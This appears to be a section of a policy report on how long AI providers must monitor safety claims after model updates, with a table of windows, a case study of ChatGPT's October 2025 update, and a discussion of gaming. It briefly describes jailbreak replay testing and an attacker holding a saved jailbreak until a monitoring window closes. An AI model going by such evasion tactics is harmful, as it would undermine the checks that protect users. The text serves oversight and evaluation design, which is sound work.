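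How much checking a safety claim needs after an update depends on whether the update changed something the claim relies on. Suppose a provider replaces the model behind a filter but leaves the filter unchanged. If the claim is that the filter blocks a known jailbreak, a day of replaying that jailbreak may be enough to renew the claim. If the claim is that people are harmed less, the provider has to check more, because a more capable model may do more damage each time something gets through. Even if the filter halved the number of failures, total harm would not fall if each failure did twice as much damage.

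If the provider is unsure, it can run the old and new versions side by side. If they perform about equally well, the earlier evidence still counts, with some added uncertainty. If the new version is clearly worse, or the comparison is too small to tell, the monitoring window restarts.

Comparing each version only with the one before it can hide a steady decline. Suppose a safeguard halves harm, and the provider then accepts any update that is up to 10% worse than the previous version. After six updates at that limit, harm would be 0.5 × 1.1^6, or 89% of its original level. After eight, it would be higher than before the safeguard existed. A provider can avoid this by keeping a copy of the original system in the laboratory and testing every new version against it.

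### Four claims and their windows

The table gives a monitoring window for each of four claims a provider might make. The figures are inferences from the evidence on attackers, users and rare events. No regulator has adopted them, and a provider with better data could justify different ones.

| | A named bypass is blocked | Attacks cost more | A failure is rarer in use | People are harmed less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
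| **Clock** | Number of replays | Hours of skilled attack, or money | Months and relevant conversations | Months and people affected |
| **Comparison** | The same attack on the old version, on the same day | The same testers and budget on both versions | Users without the change, over the same period | Similar people without the change, using records from outside the company |
| **Minimum evidence** | 300 varied replays without a success | Three times as many hours as the claimed average, without a success | Three months, and enough failures to detect the claimed fall (about 75 for a halving) | One year, or as long as the harm takes to develop, plus time for reports to arrive |
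| **Expiry** | After 30 days without a new replay | After three months | After as long again as the provider observed, up to a year | After one year |
| **Reopen if** | The bypass works once, or the filter changes | Someone publishes a new attack method, or the model or its safeguards change | The provider changes the model, filter or permitted uses, or failures pass a preset limit | A serious incident occurs, the system gains new uses, or harm moves to another service |

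**A named bypass is blocked.** A provider can make this claim on the day of the patch. If 300 replays of the attack all fail, the rule of three puts its success rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The replays should include reworded versions of the attack and different dates in the model's instructions, because changing the date alone can make an old jailbreak fail. The provider should repeat the replays monthly for at least seven months, since people usually took 50 to 200 days to notice that a Linux security fix was incomplete.

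**Attacks take more effort.** To claim that a universal jailbreak takes more than 100 hours to find on average, a provider needs about 300 hours of skilled testing without finding one. It also needs to know how long the same testers, using current methods, take to break the old version. The claim expires quickly because attackers' tools keep improving. If the length of task that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every 4.3 months, it will grow by about 62% in three months.

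A claim that **a failure is rarer in use** should state a monitoring window of three months, which is long enough for many users to adapt and for some attackers to recover. DDoS attacks recovered from the police seizures within about six weeks. If users' response to a change reaches half its final size in a month and the remainder keeps halving each month, about 88% of the response would be visible after three months. A before-after comparison can replace a comparison with an untreated group only if the fall in failures is large and sudden.

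Meeting this minimum doesn't prove that the gain has stopped fading. With 75 failures, a provider can usually detect a halving of the failure rate, but it would need about ten times as many to detect the loss of half that gain. The claim therefore expires after a further period equal to the one the provider monitored. Three months of data support a claim about the next three months, and a claim about a full year requires a year of monitoring.

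**People are harmed less.** The monitoring window for this claim is the hardest to justify with a number. A year covers every season and leaves time for harm to be discovered late, since the agencies affected by the two 2026 incidents learned of them about 80 days late. A company with a good comparison group could defend a shorter window for harm that appears within hours, while one studying fairness in hiring might need two years.

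### Testing the table on ChatGPT's October update

OpenAI's October 2025 update is a borderline case because the company reported a 65% to 80% fall in poor responses after at most 24 days and replaced the model on day 40.

The figure describes the model's responses rather than harm to users, so it belongs in the third column. ChatGPT has so many users that OpenAI could probably have counted 75 poor responses within days, but 24 days is well short of three months. So in October the company had good grounds to report an early improvement, but not to expect it to last.

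Under a strict reading, OpenAI could never have met the standard, because the October model was the default for only 40 days. That reading is unhelpful because it would let a company claim a safety gain if it left a mediocre model unchanged for a year, but not if it improved its model every six weeks.

A claim can cover later versions if it is about the service and each version is compared with the one from August. GPT-5.1 Instant still did better than the August model, so the claim that ChatGPT had improved since August still held, at least in OpenAI's tests. The 65% to 80% figure did not carry over to the new version, and OpenAI would have had to measure it again.

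The decision is harder for emotional reliance. The tests and the early live comparisons both suggested a decline from October, though the live results were uncertain. A cautious provider would restart the three-month window for that category and continue the current one for mental health, while checking the live figures more often. A stricter provider could restart both, since the tests showed a small decline in each. The provider can't settle that choice from the table unless it has said beforehand how large a decline would reopen the claim.

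### Are fixed windows arbitrary?

The exact length of any monitoring window is partly arbitrary, since a gain is no more real on day 90 than on day 89. Using the same window for every product can also waste effort, as the history of the 18-month drug review shows.

The FDA kept fixed periods when it adopted a risk-based approach. It still uses three years of weekly checks because staff need a definite schedule to follow. Choosing the period before the results arrive matters more than its exact length. A provider that chooses the end date afterwards can stop in whichever month looks best, which will usually be the first if the gain halves every two months.

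A provider should be able to depart from the table if it explains why in advance. For example, if attackers got past each of its last five patches within ten days, a six-week window might be long enough to learn most of what it needs to know about the sixth.

### The cost of watching

Monitoring can be expensive. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues described high computing costs, a shortage of qualified staff and studies that waited months for internal approval. Some said companies may avoid monitoring because of the cost.

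Reading 100,000 conversations a month at one minute each takes about 1,670 hours, or roughly ten full-time reviewers. One person could read a random tenth, but finding the same number of failures would take ten times as long. Automated graders can reduce the work, as long as people check enough of their decisions to measure the errors.

The expense is a good reason not to require the fourth claim from everybody, but a weaker reason to reject monitoring windows in general, because the cost depends on what the provider wants to claim. Replaying a known jailbreak 300 times costs very little. A company that can't afford a year of research on harm can still say that it blocked a named bypass, and readers will know that this claim is narrow. Small operators using the same model could also pool their results.

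### Gaming the clock

Once a measure becomes a target, people find ways to improve the measure without improving what it stands for. Workshop participants raised this problem, known as Goodhart's law, as a major difficulty for monitoring. A provider could rename its product to escape a bad record, or keep the name after a major change to preserve a good one. It could also move unfavorable cases into a category it doesn't report, or lower its reported failure rate by looking for failures less carefully.

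Several of these tricks become harder if the provider publishes the definition of failure, the comparison and the start date before the change goes live. The provider should also keep expired and withdrawn claims on the public record, so that readers don't see only the successes. An outside tester could catch careless monitoring by secretly adding known failures to the data and reporting how many the provider found.

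Attackers can use a published timetable too. Someone with a saved jailbreak might wait until the monitoring window closes and the provider relaxes another protection. This strategy depends on knowing when the claim can no longer be revoked. If one confirmed failure can reopen the claim at any time, that point never comes, and unannounced retests make the attacker's planning harder. The provider would also need to be able to restore the protection it relaxed, which may be impossible if it has already released the model's files for anyone to download.
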